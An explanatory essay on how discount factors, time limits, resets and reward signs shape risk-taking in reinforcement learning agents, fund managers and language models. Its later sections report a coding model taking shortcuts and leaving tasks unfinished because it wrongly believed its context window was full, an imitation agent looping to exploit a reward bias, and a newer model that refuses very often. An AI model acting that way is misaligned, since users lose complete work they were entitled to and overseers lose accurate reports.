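| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99999 | about 100,000 steps |

When permanent harm is rarer, the agent must look further ahead before it avoids the risk. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper bound on the threshold for any finite task, but calculating the bound requires knowing the task's rewards and probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't.

### Should agents in continuing tasks discount at all?

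Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting is the wrong objective for large continuing tasks. A policy is usually defined as optimal if it has the highest discounted return from every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action separately in each state. But large tasks have too many states for this, so designers use function approximation, in which a neural network or other compact formula covers all the states at once. The network can't represent every policy, and of those it can, one may be better from some states and another from others, in which case the definition doesn't determine which is best.

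To rank the policies, the designer has to decide how much each state matters. Naik and colleagues reject weighting only the starting states, because the agent may never return to them. Weighting states by how often the agent visits them seems more natural, but then γ has no effect on the ranking. If the first state is drawn from the agent's long-run pattern of visits, the expected reward at every step is the average reward r̄, and the discounted total is

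r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ)

For any fixed γ, the policy with the highest total is the one with the highest average reward.

Common algorithms can fail to maximise average reward when γ is too low. Q-learning, for example, chooses the action with the highest discounted value from the agent's current state, so a low γ makes it prefer a reward of 1 now to a reward of 2 five steps later. Raising γ far enough would solve this, but Naik and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance how high γ must be and that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (2021) supports their position, arguing that average reward avoids the short-sightedness of discounting.

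Naik and colleagues are right that the usual definition is incomplete, but a designer can complete it by specifying the starting states. This is reasonable if the agent's early performance matters most. For an agent meant to run indefinitely, a better reason to discount is that it makes learning easier. Dewanto and Gallagher, who favour average reward in many continuing tasks, explain that each round of a standard discounted calculation multiplies the error in the estimated values by at most γ, so the estimates converge. Without discounting, the basic method may not converge. Discounting also makes the learning signal less noisy, and a low γ can protect an agent whose model of its task is inaccurate.

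The error from discounting can also be small. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) studies algorithms that improve a policy in small steps in the direction that seems to raise its return. It proves that discounting biases this direction by an amount at most proportional to 1 − γ. Dewanto and Gallagher found that γ doesn't always have to be very close to 1. In one small navigation task, the threshold was about 0.83, and values near it led to good long-run policies faster than higher values did.

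Discounting sometimes helps even when rewards arrive far beyond the horizon. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) used tasks lasting up to about 2,000 steps, where the goal was to maximize the undiscounted total reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.00004, yet agents trained with discounting performed better than those trained without it. An agent may do better when trained on a slightly wrong objective if the right one is too hard to learn.

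Average-reward methods are improving, but *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) notes that few of them work with deep neural networks. Many also assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, which rules out the permanent fall in Thoppe and colleagues' example. A common compromise, which Wan and colleagues used in their study of continuing tasks, is to train agents with discounted algorithms and judge them by average reward. A designer can then adjust γ until the average reward is high. But if a permanent harm occurs only once in 10,000 steps, tests of a few hundred steps will usually miss it, and a γ too low to avoid the harm may appear to work best.

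## How do episode endings, deadlines and resets change the risks an agent takes?

Discounting gradually reduces the weight of future rewards, while the end of an episode removes them all at once. An ending is called a termination when the task itself is over, as when a robot reaches its goal or a car crashes. It is called a truncation when something outside the task stops the episode, usually a time limit that the designer set so that the agent can start again elsewhere and gather more varied experience. The agent could have earned more rewards after a truncation but not after a termination, so an algorithm that treats the two the same way can learn to give up rewards that were within reach.

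### Time limits and the value of what comes next

Q-learning, described earlier, is one of many algorithms that learn by bootstrapping, which means improving one estimate with the help of another. After each step it moves its old estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ × V(s′)

Here r is the reward for the step and V(s′) is the current estimate of the return from the next situation, s′, onwards. Nothing follows a termination, so the target there is just r. Pardo and colleagues say that a common mistake is to use this target at time limits too. Doing so sets V(s′) to zero, however good the agent's position is.

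For tasks with no natural time limit, one proposed remedy is to keep γV(s′), the discounted value estimate of the next state, in the target when the time limit stops a run, and to drop it only at terminations. The agent never collects the later rewards in that run, but the target still includes an estimate of them.

The error can be large. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step of an endless task and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the true value of its position is 100. If the designer stops each run after 100 steps and the agent can't observe the time left, one update in a hundred counts the current reward but no future reward. The time limit then acts as a second discount factor of 0.99, and the estimate settles where V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, which is about 50.

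Pardo and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small grid with a prize of 50 in one corner and a prize of 20 in the opposite one. Each move cost 1 and staying put cost nothing. A run began in a random cell and stopped after three steps, or earlier if the agent reached a prize. They trained three agents with Q-learning:

| How the agent handles the limit | What it learns to do |
|---|---|
| As an ending, with the time left hidden | Head for the closest prize, even when there is too little time |
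| As an ending, with the time left visible | Head for the closest prize if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| Bootstraps at the limit | Head for the prize of 50 |

When the time left is hidden, a third of the updates in most cells use the shorter target, so value falls quickly with distance from the larger prize. The paper's formula gives values of about 49, 31, 20 and 12 for cells one, two, three and four steps away. With bootstrapping at the limit, the values are about 49, 48, 46 and 45, so the larger prize is worth walking to even from far away.

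The best agent depends on whether the time limit is part of the task or used only for training. If somebody will switch the agent off after three steps, it should know how much time is left and ignore any prize it can't reach. If the limit exists only for training, the agent should bootstrap, which means counting the reward it estimates it would earn after the cutoff.

Another of Pardo and colleagues' examples illustrates the late risk-taking mentioned earlier. At each step, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap, where it gets a reward of -1 at every later step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward, behaved similarly. When runs lasted 300 steps and the robot could see how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward at the end, and would have fallen if the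 run had continued.

By contrast, a Hopper trained with bootstrapping at the time limit learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours, although no training episode lasted more than 200 steps. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) confirmed the benefit of bootstrapping with a different algorithm. The gains were largest for simulated robots that often survived until the time limit.

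Bootstrapping works only if the estimate V(s′) is accurate. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting situations, because short runs from a fixed start may never reach large parts of the task. For example, a machine might overheat only after 1,000 steps, while every training run starts with a cold machine and lasts 300 steps. The agent will never encounter the overheating in training, so it will overrate whatever causes it.

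### Cutting off a language model's answer

Truncation also affects language models. In reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, an episode is normally one answer, and it ends when the model outputs an end-of-text marker. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that the episode's length therefore depends on the model's own policy. Designers also set a maximum length, and many training systems penalize any answer that exceeds it, even if its reasoning is sound.

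*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a small reasoning model trained under a length limit, with cut-off answers counted as wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the model used tokens 71 percent more efficiently, but its accuracy on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, fell by 4.1 points. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy fell by 9.7 points. Over 75 percent of the model's answers to the AIME problems had been longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15 percent on an easier set. The limit therefore reduced accuracy most on problems where long reasoning was most useful.

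Researchers disagree about whether to punish truncated answers. According to *DAPO* (2025), doing so can confuse a model about whether its reasoning was valid and seriously disrupt training. The paper describes leaving these answers out of the update or imposing a penalty that grows gradually as an answer gets too long. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes tests of several ways of leaving truncated answers out. In those tests, punishing truncated answers made the model more efficient and did not prevent it from improving when it later received a longer limit.

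The two findings are compatible if the short limit is only a temporary stage of training. Learning to finish in time is also useful if the model will eventually have to answer within 8,000 tokens. The penalty does harm when the training limit is much shorter than the limit in use, because it then discourages long checks that the model would have had room for.

### Why the sign of the reward matters

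Even when an ending is real, its value to the agent depends on what the agent would have earned by continuing. The agent earns zero after the episode ends, which is worse than continuing to collect bonuses but better than continuing to receive penalties.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches a goal 30 steps away, where it receives 10. Falling ends the episode with a reward of −5. Walking to the goal gives a total of −20 and falling at once gives −5, so the robot falls. If the designer instead rewards it with +1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, staying upright forever is worth 100. Walking to the goal, which ends the episode, is worth only about 33, so the robot never goes there. An observer might call the robot reckless in the first case and timid in the second, but in both cases it is risk-neutral and faces no uncertainty.

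In a continuing task, which never ends, adding the same constant to every reward raises the return of every policy equally, so their ranking doesn't change. Wan and colleagues point out that doing this in an episodic task changes the problem, because the constant is added more times in longer episodes. Even in continuing tasks, almost all of the algorithms they tested learned far worse policies when they added 100 to every reward, because the large constant masked the small differences between good and bad situations.

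Designers can introduce such a constant without noticing. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied agents that learn by imitating an expert. A classifier estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. One popular reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it also rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, while another, log D, is never positive, so it also rewards the agent for ending the episode.

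The example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator could instead go from state 2 back to state 1 once before finishing. The classifier gives almost no reward for the step back, since the expert never takes it. But the imitator then goes from state 1 to state 2 again and receives the reward for that move a second time. With the values in the paper and γ = 0.99, the detour earns 1.06 and the expert's direct route 0.77.

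The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained Hopper with a classifier that gave D = 0.5 for every action, so the robot received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright is a large part of success in that task.

In two tasks where a robot arm had to finish quickly, the positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by having the algorithm learn a reward for the state after the ending, instead of assuming that this reward is zero. If experts usually finish the task, the learned reward makes finishing valuable. With this change, the agent quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

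Designers also commonly adjust the survival bonus by hand. Reda and colleagues tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step for a simulated walker and then tested the policies without any bonus. With 0 the walker tended to fall forward, and with 5 it balanced without taking a step. The default of 1 worked best, but nothing about walking determines that number. The bonus has to be large enough compared with the other rewards to make falling unattractive, and small enough that moving forward still matters.

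### An agent that can fail for good

A risk-neutral agent can look loss-averse when it is close to permanent failure. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* calculates the best policy for such an agent. The agent has resources S and fails permanently if S falls to zero or below. At each step, it chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and its reward is the change in S. The discount factor γ is 0.95. The paper's two main examples differ in whether S tends to grow or shrink.

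| | Good prospects | Bad prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | +1 | −16 |
| Risky action | +24 (65%) or −30 (35%) | +30 (40%) or −50 (60%) |
| Average of the risky action | +5.1 | −18 |
| Value of having failed | −100 | −100,000 |
| Best action close to failure | Safe, in the nearest 30 positions | Risky, in the nearest 16 positions |
| Best action far from failure | Risky | Safe |

When prospects are good, an agent far from failure can expect a discounted total of about 5.1/0.05 = 102. If it has 30 or less, a single loss would make it fail and forfeit that total. The agent therefore takes the safe action, gaining 1 at a time, until it can survive a loss, even though the risky action earns five times as much on average.

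When prospects are bad, both actions shrink the agent's resources on average, and it will eventually fail whatever it does. With resources of 16 or less, the safe action makes it fail at the next step, while the risky one gives it a 40 percent chance of carrying on. Delay helps because discounting takes 5 percent off the penalty for each step, which is 5,000 at first. The risky action's average result is only 2 worse, so the agent gambles. In all 69 versions of this problem in the paper, the agent gambled in the positions nearest to failure. This boldness depends on discounting, because an inevitable penalty would otherwise be just as bad whenever it came.

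The paper also measures how unequally a loss and a win change the agent's prospects. If V(S) is the value of having resources S, the loss-sensitivity ratio is

λ*(S) = [V(S) − V(S after a loss)] / [V(S after a win) − V(S)]

When prospects are good, this ratio settles at a constant far from failure. V(S) is always somewhat below the 102 that the agent could expect if failure were impossible. Far from failure, each win multiplies this shortfall by some number z between 0 and 1. If a loss is r times as large as a win, it multiplies the shortfall by z⁻ʳ. The shortfall now must equal the discounted average of the shortfall after the next step, so with a probability p of winning,

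γ[pz + (1 − p)z⁻ʳ] = 1

A loss adds z⁻ʳ − 1 times the shortfall and a win removes 1 − z times the shortfall. The ratio is therefore

λ* = (z⁻ʳ − 1) / (1 − z)

In the example with good prospects, r is 30/24 = 1.25 and z is about 0.60. A win removes 40 percent of the shortfall and a loss adds 89 percent, so the ratio is 2.23. The ratio would still be 2.14 if wins and losses were the same size, so most of the excess over 1 comes from the possibility of failure. The absolute size of wins and losses doesn't matter, because the formula contains only r.

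The ratio of 2.23 is close to the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people, but the match means little because the ratio depends on how often the agent wins. With wins and losses of equal size, it is 1.55 if the agent wins 55 percent of the time and 4.34 if it wins 80 percent.

A high ratio also does not make the agent refuse gambles. When the agent is far from failure, the ratio is 2.23, but it takes the risky action every time. Both changes in value are tiny compared with the average gain of 5.1, so their ratio hardly affects the decision. The agent's choices look loss-averse only in the 30 positions where one bad result would cause failure. The paper warns against interpreting λ* as an estimate of the psychological λ.

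A Q-learning agent that did not know the probabilities learned nearly the same values over 500,000 episodes. During training, it acted at random half the time and started each episode from a random position. It could therefore fail repeatedly without consequences, whereas an agent that can fail only once has to learn about failure some other way.

### Behind the target as time runs out

A deadline can also make an agent take more risks when only reaching a target counts. Pardo and colleagues built a small driving task in which a car is stuck behind a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step it can wait, which moves it forward one place 50 percent of the time, or overtake, which moves it forward 80 percent of the time but causes a crash 10 percent of the time. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, so crashing is no worse than missing the deadline.

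With unlimited time and no discounting, the car should always wait, because it is certain to arrive eventually. With one place to go and one step left, it should overtake, because overtaking gives it an 80 percent chance of arriving and waiting gives it only 50 percent. With one place to go and two steps left, it should wait first, then overtake if it has not arrived. This plan succeeds 90 percent of the time. Overtaking first succeeds 88 percent of the time, assuming the car stays where it is when overtaking neither works nor causes a crash.

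The agent given the remaining time learned to adjust its driving to the deadline. Agents without that information each settled on a fixed mix of waiting and overtaking, and the mix differed between training runs.

The same reasoning applies to money or points. Suppose an agent is k short of its target, and its gain in the remaining time is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation d. Its chance of reaching the target is

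Φ((m − k)/d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m is less than k, a larger d raises this chance, and if m is greater than k, a larger d lowers it. The table shows an agent that is 10 short.

| Expected gain in the time left | Chance of success with d = 3 | Chance of success with d = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 31% |
| 16 | 98% | 69% |

An agent that expects to fall short of its target will even accept a lower expected gain in exchange for more variance. If raising d from 3 to 12 turned its expected gain of 4 into an expected loss of 5, its chance of success would still rise from 2 to 11 percent. The agent gambles because missing the target by 40 is no worse for it than missing by 6, not because it likes risk for its own sake. If the shortfall carried over into the next period, or the agent had to bear its losses, gambling would be less attractive.

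Shortening the period creates more deadlines and leaves less time before each one to catch up through ordinary good results. An agent with a yearly target can recover from a bad January without doing anything unusual, but an agent with a monthly target may have to choose by the third week between failing and gambling.

### Fund managers at mid-year

Mutual fund managers face a similar situation every calendar year. Investors put a lot of new money into the year's best funds but distinguish much less between mediocre and poor ones, and managers earn fees on the money they manage. A manager who is behind in July therefore has more to gain from a very good second half than to lose from a bad one.

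Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, examined 334 growth-oriented American funds from 1976 to 1991. As they explain in strategy+business, they divided the funds into mid-year winners and losers and compared the volatility of each fund's returns in the first and second halves of the year. Losers tended to increase their volatility more than winners did. The difference grew over the years, as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance.

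Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that the effect disappeared when he measured volatility with daily returns instead of monthly ones. The monthly estimates were biased because each day's return is correlated with the next.

Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, identified a different bias. Sorting funds by mid-year performance also sorts them by how much risk they took in the first half of the year. Unusually high or low risk tends to return to normal, so the groups' risk levels can change differently even if no manager reacts to the rankings. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that managers who were behind raised their risk. Li and Tiwari (2022), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments and Fund Active Share*, examined funds' holdings and found that funds with poor results after three quarters tended to move further from their benchmark in the last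 quarter and take more downside risk. The evidence suggested that their managers were not acting on better information.

*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2025), the largest of these studies, argues instead that the leader has the most reason to change its risk. In the model, the fund with the best total return wins everything, and taking risk carries no penalty. With three or more funds, all of them start at the maximum risk. Funds that are behind at mid-year would like to take more risk but are already at the limit, while a leader that is far enough ahead can protect its position by cutting its risk to the minimum. A leader with a small lead does better to keep taking risks, because one of its rivals is likely to get lucky.

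Chen and colleagues tested the model on daily returns covering 58,419 fund-years from 1999 to 2022. Funds in the top fifth at mid-year lowered their annual volatility in the second half by 0.42 percentage points relative to funds in the middle. Funds with larger leads lowered it by a further 0.63 points for every extra point of lead. When they compared the first half of the year with December alone, the top group's reduction was 0.82 points.

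The bottom fifth also lowered their volatility at mid-year, by 0.34 points, which neither the model nor the older theory predicts. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers with very poor results may fear losing their jobs. In that case they have something to lose by falling further behind, so the main reason for gambling no longer applies. By December the bottom group's reduction was no longer distinguishable from zero.

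These studies support the view that rankings within a year affect how much risk managers take. The evidence that leaders protect their position is stronger than the evidence that losers gamble, and either behavior could explain a finding that losers take more risk than winners. The average changes in risk are small compared with the funds' average volatility of 20 percent, although the few funds with very large leads changed their risk much more.

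### What a reset hides

Reinforcement learning agents usually start each episode in a restored environment. Suppose a delivery robot can save 1 per step by driving in a way that wears out its motor over a 100-step run, and a new motor costs 150. If every run starts with a new motor, the robot gains 100 by driving this way and never pays the 150. Bootstrapping at the end of the run doesn't solve this by itself, because the algorithm can learn what a worn motor is worth only if the robot can observe the wear and some runs continue with it.

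Resets without a penalty can also remove the caution that permanent failure produces. In the earlier example with good prospects, if failing returned the agent to a strong position worth 102 and its later rewards still counted, it would take the risky action from every position, including those where it had previously played safe.

Wan and colleagues compared several ways of treating resets, using standard algorithms and simulated robots. In one set of tasks, the robot returned to its starting position whenever it was about to fall or had flipped over. Some agents trained on an episodic version of these tasks and others on a continuing version, in which each reset carried a penalty of 10. The researchers then ran both kinds of policy for 10,000 steps of the continuing task. They also trained agents with reset penalties of 1 and 100. The table shows the results for Humanoid, a simulated human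 figure, with the SAC algorithm. The rewards in the last two rows exclude the reset penalties.

| Treatment of a reset in training | Reward per step | Resets in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Later rewards don't count | 6.16 | 1.4 |
| Costs 10, later rewards count | 8.01 | 163.5 |
| Costs 1, later rewards count | 7.64 | 215.3 |
| Costs 100, later rewards count | 7.61 | 2.2 |

In the episodic version, a robot that falls loses all of its later rewards. At about 6 per step and γ = 0.99, these are worth roughly 600. In the continuing version, it loses only 10 and a little time, so it risks less by moving more aggressively. Most of the other robots and algorithms showed the same pattern.

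The agent with a reset cost of 100 fell almost as rarely as the episodic one but received considerably more reward, so avoiding falls doesn't fully explain the episodic agent's lower reward. Raising the reset cost worked less well for Ant, a four-legged robot. It lowered the reward per step from 7.61 to 6.67 with SAC, and from 7.13 to 4.60 with another algorithm, DDPG, without reducing DDPG's number of resets. Wan and colleagues conclude that designers have to tune the reset cost as a setting of the algorithm, even though it is supposed to describe the task.

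For a robot that will later work outside a simulator, the penalty for falling that produces the best learning may not come close to matching the damage from a real fall. If a fall breaks the robot, 163 falls in 10,000 steps is a terrible result, even if the reward per step is high.

Removing resets makes learning much harder. Wan and colleagues compared runs without resets to runs with occasional random resets in five other tasks. In a swimming task, three of the four algorithms earned final rewards about 5 to 15 times as high with random resets as without them. These figures use the best of three reset rates and subtract the reward a random policy would earn.

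Resets helped by moving agents out of bad situations they had failed to escape, such as lying on the ground in a task that rewarded standing up. They also kept agents close to familiar situations. Without resets, the swimmer kept rotating in one direction, so the angle it observed grew to values it had never seen. When Wan and colleagues changed the angles to return to the same number after each full turn, the same three algorithms improved greatly without any resets.

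In another set of tasks, the agents could decide when to reset. They often did about as well as with automatic resets, and occasionally better. On Humanoid, though, every algorithm did considerably worse, and DDPG's final policy earned less reward than random actions did with automatic resets. A robot that chooses when to reset must learn to recognise when it can't recover, which is difficult with so many possible positions.

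Wan and colleagues chose the tasks without resets so that an agent could recover from almost any situation. They gave Ant a wider range of leg movement so that it could right itself, and left out Hopper because it can't get up after a fall. Their results therefore show how hard it is to learn without resets when an agent can recover from nearly all its mistakes, but not how these algorithms would behave if a mistake could do permanent damage, which is when free resets are most misleading.

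## What has been observed in language model agents?

The designer of a reinforcement learning agent chooses its objective, so we can calculate how the agent should treat an early loss. Developers train language models to predict text and then to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Neither stage sets a λ, a discount factor or an accounting period, so researchers have to infer these from the models' behavior. Most experiments so far use single choices with stated odds.

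### The investment task with language models

For a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Myopic Loss Aversion (MLA) Revisited*, Wang (2025) repeated Gneezy and Potters' investment task with people and with agents built on DeepSeek language models. Both groups took less risk when feedback was frequent. Wang also let people consult DeepSeek as an adviser. Those who accepted its advice became more inclined to leave things as they were, while those who rejected it took more risk when feedback was frequent.

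Each unit staked in this gamble earns 1/6 on average, so a risk-neutral agent would stake everything however often it saw results. The DeepSeek agents were therefore not simply maximising their expected winnings. Explaining their behaviour is much harder, because the original design changes both how often agents see results and how long they are committed to a stake. Schwaiger and colleagues found that commitment matters more in people. Researchers could cheaply separate the two effects in language models by running thousands of sessions and varying each length separately, although results from one model would apply only to that model.

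The agents may also have copied the answer. Papers and textbooks have described Gneezy and Potters' result since 1997, and a model trained on them could reproduce it without giving losses any extra weight. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers test for this kind of copying. They tell models that people in an experiment were loss-averse, or the opposite, and check whether the models adopt the same bias. They also vary the size of the group in the report. A similar test would work for the investment task. If agents bet more with frequent feedback after reading a false report that people do so, their usual caution probably comes from what they have read.

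Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest other test, reported in *Large language models capable of distinguishing between single and repeated gambles*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early OpenAI models, whether they would accept each of nine gambles, played either once or repeatedly. Each gamble gained an average of 750 yuan per round. For example, one offered an even chance of winning 2,000 yuan or losing 500. According to the paper's regression, GPT-3.5 accepted 87 percent of the single gambles and 92 percent of the repeated ones, while GPT-4 accepted 74 percent and 87 percent.

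The models' answers resemble those of Samuelson's colleague, but ordinary loss aversion can't explain them. In each of the nine gambles, the expected gain is 1,000 yuan and the expected loss is 250, so the break-even λ for a single round is 4. A model with a λ of 2 would accept all nine, whether played once or repeatedly. GPT-4's refusals could come from a dislike of variable outcomes, or from a learned rule to be careful with a single bet and trust the average over many.

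Some evidence favours the learned rule. Zhou and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a later model, to write strategies for single and repeated gambles. Its answers distinguished the two and drew on the right theory for each, so its training data presumably included explanations of the difference. After reading texts written by the model, people took more risk in single gambles and less in repeated ones.

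### Loss aversion and narrow framing

Myopic loss aversion requires both loss aversion and narrow framing, the habit of judging each result separately. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) used different questions to test for each. They gave 16 problems from psychology to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, and sorted the answers into rational, human-like and other. The table shows how often the four main models gave the human-like answer in 100 attempts.

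| Model | Loss aversion | Narrow framing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 81% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 100% |

Of the four models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave both answers, so based on these questions, we would expect only Gemini to show myopic loss aversion. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B framed narrowly, but that makes no difference unless a model also gives extra weight to losses.

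The prediction is weak even for Gemini. The narrow framing question is adapted from a problem about driving to another shop to save $5, which people are more willing to do when the item is cheap. A model could give the human-like answer to this question and still add up its investment results over a year.

Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to the questions about preferences. Bini and colleagues suggest that this is partly because developers increasingly rely on human ratings in training. If the trend toward human-like answers had continued, current models would be at least as loss-averse as people. Telling the models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by only about 4 percentage points.

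### Newer models and expected value

The trend appears to have reversed once developers began training models to reason. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between uncertain payoffs. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much as an agent maximising its expected payoff would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1, compared with below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat. Whether a choice was about gains or losses made a large difference to the conversational models but little to the reasoning models.

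Training in mathematical reasoning seems to be the main cause of the difference between the conversational and reasoning groups. A small Qwen model trained to follow instructions behaved like the conversational group, and a version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning group. The difference makes Wang's result harder to interpret, because a gap between frequent and infrequent feedback would be surprising in DeepSeek-R1 but not in DeepSeek-Chat.

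An agent at work is seldom told the odds and has to judge from the results it sees. Ge and colleagues imitated this by replacing the odds with a record of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The leading reasoning models changed their choices only moderately, but the conversational models and most of the smaller open reasoning models moved much further from maximising expected payoff. An agent that reliably maximises expected payoff when it can read the odds may therefore do so less reliably when it has to learn them. But the models received each record all at once and made only one choice, so they could not react to each loss as it came. The study also used only three pairs of gambles.

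In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models. Their basic gamble pays 20 tokens (points with no value outside the game) or nothing, with equal probability. The model chooses between this gamble and a sure amount, which the researchers vary from 5 to 15 tokens. The point where it switches to the sure amount measures its attitude to risk. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5, because the sure amount rises in whole tokens and the model takes the sure 10 when the options are equal. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49.

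The likely explanation is that newer models calculate each option's expected value and choose the higher one. Older models were closer to risk-neutral when they reasoned before answering or saw all eleven sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. Showing the choices together did not lengthen the accounting period, because they were alternative versions of the same question and there were no results to add up.

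Some current models remain cautious, especially when they decide for somebody else. The table shows where five of them switched when the tokens went to the model itself and when they went to a person. The last column gives a rough λ for the choices made for a person, assuming the model treats the sure amount c as its starting point. The gamble then offers a gain of 20 − c or a loss of c, and the model switches where 20 − c = λc, so λ = 20/c − 1.

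| Model | For itself | For a person | Implied λ for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | about 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 1.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 1.6 |

In Gneezy and Potters' gamble, an agent should refuse a single round but accept a block of three only if its λ is between 1.25 and 1.56. Based on the figures above, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 should do this when betting for a person, and Kimi K3 is a borderline case. Opus 5 should accept both when betting for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol should accept both whoever gets the money. But a model that valued each extra token less than the one before could switch between accepting and refusing gambles at the same points without being loss averse. Running the investment task with these models would be a better test than running more single gambles.

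The amount at stake also affects how much risk a model takes. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million while keeping its relative spread the same. Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5 percent of the average value to avoid the risk at $10, and about 15 percent at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8 percent. A longer period between decisions could therefore make such a model more cautious if it means placing one large bet instead of many small ones. Loss aversion predicts less caution when the longer period combines many independent results. An experiment that lengthens the period should keep the total at stake constant, or it will mix the two effects.

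### When the caution is justified

Mikaelson and colleagues also presented the gambles as realistic decisions. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen scenarios. In one, a teachers' pension fund could earn a steady return for ten years or take an even chance of a much higher or much lower one. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave up substantial expected return for the steady option.

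In a sample answer, Opus 5 calculated that the risky fund had the higher expected return but rejected it, on the grounds that a shortfall would harm people who could not easily recover. The numbers in the question don't include this harm, as with the earlier agent whose small loss could end a much larger income. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but this explanation fits another of the paper's findings. When a scenario stated that a bad result would trigger a definite consequence, such as regulators seizing a bank, models' cautious choices hardly changed with the wording.

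Another scenario offered an AI system a choice between a guaranteed right to make 14 percent of its decisions without human review and a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10 percent. Opus 5 chose the 14 percent and explained that it did not value independence for its own sake. That reason isn't risk aversion, because an agent that doesn't want more independence has no reason to gamble for it, whatever its attitude to risk.

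Mikaelson and colleagues report that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 is even more risk-averse and very often refuses. They worry that leading models may be moving towards extremes, either refusing too much or sticking to expected value regardless of context. All their gambles have even odds, so the results are little evidence about rare disasters. The study also tests only single choices, which can show that a model dislikes risk but not the period over which it adds up its results.

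### When the context window seems nearly full

Language model agents face their own kind of ending when a long task fills their context window. This is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (here word fragments, not points in a game). Once the window is full, the software around the model must discard or summarise some of the earlier text.

Cognition noticed an effect of this limit when it rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it judged that its context window was nearly full, even when it had plenty of room. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Instructions at the start of the prompt didn't prevent the shortcuts and unfinished tasks,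 so the engineers had to repeat the instructions at the end.

Cognition then found a better solution, which was to switch on a version of the model with a context window of a million tokens but let it use only 200,000. The shortcuts stopped, although the model had no more room to work in than before. This is good evidence that the apparent limit caused the behaviour, though Cognition published no measurements of the effect.

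Sonnet 4.5 resembled the agents with a visible time limit in Pardo and colleagues' experiments, which stayed put when a prize was too far away to reach. Giving up on a long task is sensible if the context window really is about to end, but the model underestimated how much was left and so avoided early losses that it could have recovered. The apparent deadline also led it to take more risks with the quality of its work, because it took shortcuts that saved tokens immediately but raised the chance of an error later.

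Near the end of the window, the model wrote more notes and summaries for later use, and sometimes spent more tokens on these than on solving the problem. An agent that ignored everything after the ending would have no reason to write them, so a simple cut-off doesn't explain everything the model did. But the model lacked skill at writing notes, and they were often poor. When the engineers relied on them instead of their own system for summarising earlier work, performance fell because the notes left out details the model later needed.

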